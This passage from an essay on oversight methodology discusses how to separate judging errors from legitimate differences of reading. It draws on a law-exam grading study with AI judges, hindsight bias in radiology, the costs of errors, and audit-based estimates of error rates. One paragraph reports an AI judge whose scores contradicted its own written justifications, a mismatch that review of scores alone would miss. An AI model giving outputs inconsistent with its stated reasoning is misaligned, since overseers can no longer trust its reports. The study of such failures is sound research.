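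Under the regulation, an essay with the right conclusion earns 0 to 1 out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if the reasoning is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. One question was whether a company was bound by a deal after a change of directors. The model answer relied on Section 1023/1 of the code, an exception for outsiders who act in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing that section, and the regulation has no rule for how many points they should lose for the omission.

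| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contested essay | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second contested essay | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third contested essay | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of the other 12 essays | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Examiner A graded all three contested essays strictly, while B and C graded them leniently. The three AI models in the table, which the researchers studied most closely, mostly scored in between. On the first essay, A considered the missing citation decisive, while B and C thought the candidate's discussion of good faith made the same point. The AI models rated the reasoning as acceptable but deducted some credit for the missing section number.

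A's consistency is evidence that A was applying a particular reading. If A overlooked good reasoning at random in one essay in ten, A would do so in all three of these essays only once in a thousand times. A also wasn't much harsher than the others on the remaining 12 essays, so general severity doesn't explain the scores. A's comment on the first essay shows that A noticed the omission and deliberately marked it down. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the regulation permits both the strict and the lenient reading.

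A could have given the same scores by consistently applying a wrongly remembered rule that candidates must cite every decisive section. The three essays answered the same question and left out the same section, so A may have made one decision and repeated it three times. A's reading also wasn't completely rigid, since a score of 2 is above the range for unusable reasoning.

One of the AI judges, GPT-5.4 Mini, did make a consistent mistake. It gave the contested essays 7.5 to 8, close to the lenient examiners' scores. Its justifications consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still chose the range for good reasoning because the conclusion was right, which the regulation doesn't allow. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have thought it shared B and C's defensible reading. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave all 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, so its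 consistency came largely from using only two scores.

The 26 AI judges didn't divide as the examiners had. Twenty-two gave the contested essays an average of 5 or more, which the researchers counted as in or near the lenient range, and three gave them an average between 4.5 and 4.9. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the three essays 5.5. No model reproduced the strict reading consistently, and larger or more expensive models were no more likely to do so.

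A developer who chose the AI judge that agreed most closely with the examiners' average would therefore get one that leaned towards B and C, and might then record A's scores as errors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of this kind of uniformity, in which AI models all interpret an ambiguous term the same way and its other legitimate meanings disappear from use.

The study has only three contested essays and three examiners, and the researchers deliberately kept the examiners from agreeing on a standard beforehand. It is still a better example than most because it includes reasons as well as scores and the gap in the regulation is easy to identify.

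### Reviewers who already know the answer

A researcher who reviews a disputed verdict usually knows what the judge missed. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias can lead reviewers to blame judges for errors that few people would have avoided.

Radiologists have studied how hindsight affects the reading of a scan, because old scans remain available after a diagnosis. Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, examined earlier mammograms from 73 patients who were later found to have breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know about the later diagnosis saw evidence of cancer in 30 patients (41%). Reviewers who could compare the earlier images with the mammogram that revealed the cancer saw evidence in 25 more, bringing the total to 55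 (75%). In nearly half of these 55 patients, then, reviewers saw the evidence only with hindsight. Most of the additional findings were areas of uneven density, and Harvey and colleagues caution that missing them was not necessarily an error.

The 41% is an imperfect measure of error too, because reviewers who don't know the diagnosis can also miss something they should have seen, and reading old images for a study differs from routine screening.

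Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an error rate of 3% to 5% in daily practice and an average of about 30% in retrospective studies. Hindsight can't explain all of that difference, because many retrospective studies select patients who turned out to be ill. Brady also notes that knowing the outcome often influences expert witnesses' view of what a reasonable radiologist would have noticed.

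Some disagreement between radiologists is legitimate, but Brady describes a study that limits how much of it can come from settled differences of opinion. Three experienced radiologists reread 60 scans without seeing the original reports, half of which they had written themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. If each had applied a stable personal standard, they should have agreed with themselves more often than with their colleagues.

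British radiologists have a professional guideline for distinguishing errors from other disagreements, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020). It counts a disagreement as an error if most radiologists should reasonably have been expected to see the overlooked finding, but not if the finding became identifiable only with hindsight and most radiologists would not have reported it at the time. A draft of the next edition, *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), reserves the word "discrepancy" for cases where reasonable practitioners might legitimately differ.

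This standard suits decisions about blame, but an oversight study that adopted it would miss an important kind of failure. If a trial is so hard to find that most judges would overlook it, a judge who overlooks it has acted reasonably, but the verdict is still a judging error. If all the judges miss the trial, the study has found a serious weakness in the oversight method, and excusing the judges would hide it.

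Hindsight can also affect how reviewers interpret the instructions. A one-year limit on "recent" trials may seem absurd once they know that a 14-month-old trial found serious harm, though they might have accepted the limit if the trial had found nothing interesting. Reviewers should therefore decide which time limits the wording permits before they learn what the summary left out.

Cancer researchers have developed ways to reduce hindsight bias that would also work in an oversight study. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), radiologists looked at each earlier mammogram before seeing the one that showed the cancer. They also used a separate category for cancers that were visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025),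 researchers mixed in 90 normal mammograms so that reviewers couldn't assume there was always something to find. Researchers auditing disputed verdicts could mix in summaries that judges had correctly passed.

### What each mistake costs

How readily researchers should accept a judge's defence depends partly on how they will use the result. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 10% of its judges' verdicts are wrong before relying on them to supervise a new model. In the invented study of 1,000 verdicts, the recorded error rate of 6.4% would support that claim, although the true rate was 12%. The developer might then deploy the model with weaker oversight than it believes it has. If researchers had instead recorded errors against too many honest judges, the developer might have spent time and money on improvements it didn't need.

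When an employer uses the same verdicts to discipline judges, an honest judge who is wrongly accused of an error can lose pay or a job. Wrongly excusing one error matters less, because a careless judge will usually make more mistakes that can reveal the problem.

The size of these costs determines how sure researchers need to be. Let P be the probability that a disputed verdict was an error, M the cost of excusing an error, and W the cost of charging a judge who made none. Excusing the verdict has an expected cost of P × M, and charging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × W. Charging is the cheaper choice when:

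P > W ÷ (W + M)

If excusing an error is nine times as bad as wrongly calling a verdict an error, which might be reasonable for a safety claim, researchers should count a verdict as an error whenever P is above 10%. If wrongly calling a verdict an error is four times as bad as excusing one, as it might be in a disciplinary case, they should do so only when P is above 80%.

In the earlier illustrative figures, the chance of error was 9% for a judge whose notes stated the reading, 46% for one who first offered it when challenged, and 86% for one whose other verdicts contradicted it. Researchers should count the 46% and 86% cases as errors in the safety figure, but hold only the 86% case against the judge when considering discipline.

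The organisation running a study should have to show that a judge held a defensible reading before it excuses a disagreement in a safety claim, and that there was no such reading before it disciplines a judge for an error. This is fair because the organisation wrote the instructions and could have asked judges to record their readings in advance. Neither outside readers nor individual judges can collect that evidence later.

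Such a strict rule for safety claims could make a good oversight method look unsafe just because its instructions were vague, but the developer can fix this by clarifying the instructions or collecting better evidence and running the study again. The rule causes a more serious problem when researchers compare two methods. Counting every doubtful case as an error is cautious when they assess one method alone, but in a comparison it can make the better method look worse if that method produces more legitimate differences. For comparisons, researchers need the most accurate estimate they can get for each method.

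Retraining a judge usually requires less proof of error than punishing one, because a short discussion of what "recent" means does little harm even if the judge did nothing wrong. But if the employer retrains every judge who disagrees with the experts, it may never learn that its instructions are unclear, and judges may stop offering readings the experts hadn't considered.

If a study's records are also used to discipline judges, those who expect punishment have a reason to defend every verdict. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps its learning meetings anonymous and separate from disciplinary processes, and advises against scoring errors there because scoring can encourage blame and reduce learning. An oversight study could similarly promise judges that their answers to the researchers won't affect their pay. The employer would then need separate evidence to discipline anyone.

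### Reporting a range and an audit

In the study of 1,000 verdicts, researchers counted 64 disagreements with the reference verdicts as judging errors and excused another 136 as differences of interpretation. If all 64 are errors, the error rate is between 6.4%, if all the excused cases were legitimate differences, and 20%, if they were all errors too. We can calculate these limits without judging the excused cases, but they are valid only if the reference verdicts are right.

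That range is too wide for most decisions. Auditors can narrow it with relatively little work by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the excused cases. Suppose they examine 50 of the 136 and find that 22 (44%) were errors. If the same share applies to all 136, about 60 were errors. Adding these to the 64 charged cases gives about 124 errors, or 12.4%. If the auditors also review all the charged cases and find that four were legitimate differences, the estimate falls to 12.0%.

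| Method | Error rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the charged cases | 6.4% | Every excuse was sound |
| Count every disagreement | 20% | No excuse was sound |
| Add the errors estimated from the audit | 12.4% (10.9% to 13.9%) | The sample was random and the audit was right |
| Also remove the four wrongful charges | 12.0% (10.5% to 13.5%) | The review of charged cases was right too |

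The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for the chance that the 50 audited cases had an unusually high or low share of errors. Auditing 100 cases would reduce the margin from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.7. Even without statistical assumptions, the audit of 50 cases and the review of the charged ones narrow the possible range to 8.2% to 16.8%, because only 86 cases remain unexamined.

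These intervals describe only the 1,000 verdicts in the study. To predict how often similar judges will err in future, a developer also has to allow for random variation in which verdicts the study included. This widens the margin to about 2.5 points. The margin is wider still if a few judges gave most of the verdicts, because one judge's mistakes tend to resemble one another.

Mistakes by the auditors could matter even more. Let s be the share of true errors that the auditors recognise, and f the share of legitimate differences that they wrongly call errors. The true share of errors among the excused cases is then:

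true share = (share found by the audit − f) ÷ (s − f)

A larger audit wouldn't correct for auditors who misjudge disagreements in either direction. If they accept too many excuses and recognise only 70% of the errors, the true share is 63% instead of 44%, and the overall error rate is 14.5% instead of 12.0%. If they recognise every error but hindsight leads them to call a fifth of the legitimate differences errors, the true share is 30% and the overall rate is 10.1%.

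Researchers can estimate s and f by including cases whose cause they already know. For example, some judges will have recorded their reading of "recent" before giving a verdict. Researchers can hide those notes from the auditors and check whether the auditors identify the cause correctly. Such cases may be easier than the ones without notes, so the auditors' accuracy on them is probably an upper limit.

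An audit like this can support or undermine a safety claim without settling every case. The estimated error rate is 12.0%, with an interval from 10.5% to 13.5%, so the developer in the example can't claim that its judges err in fewer than 10% of their verdicts. But the audit doesn't identify which of the 86 unexamined cases were errors, so an employer can't use it to hold any of the judges who gave those verdicts responsible for an error.
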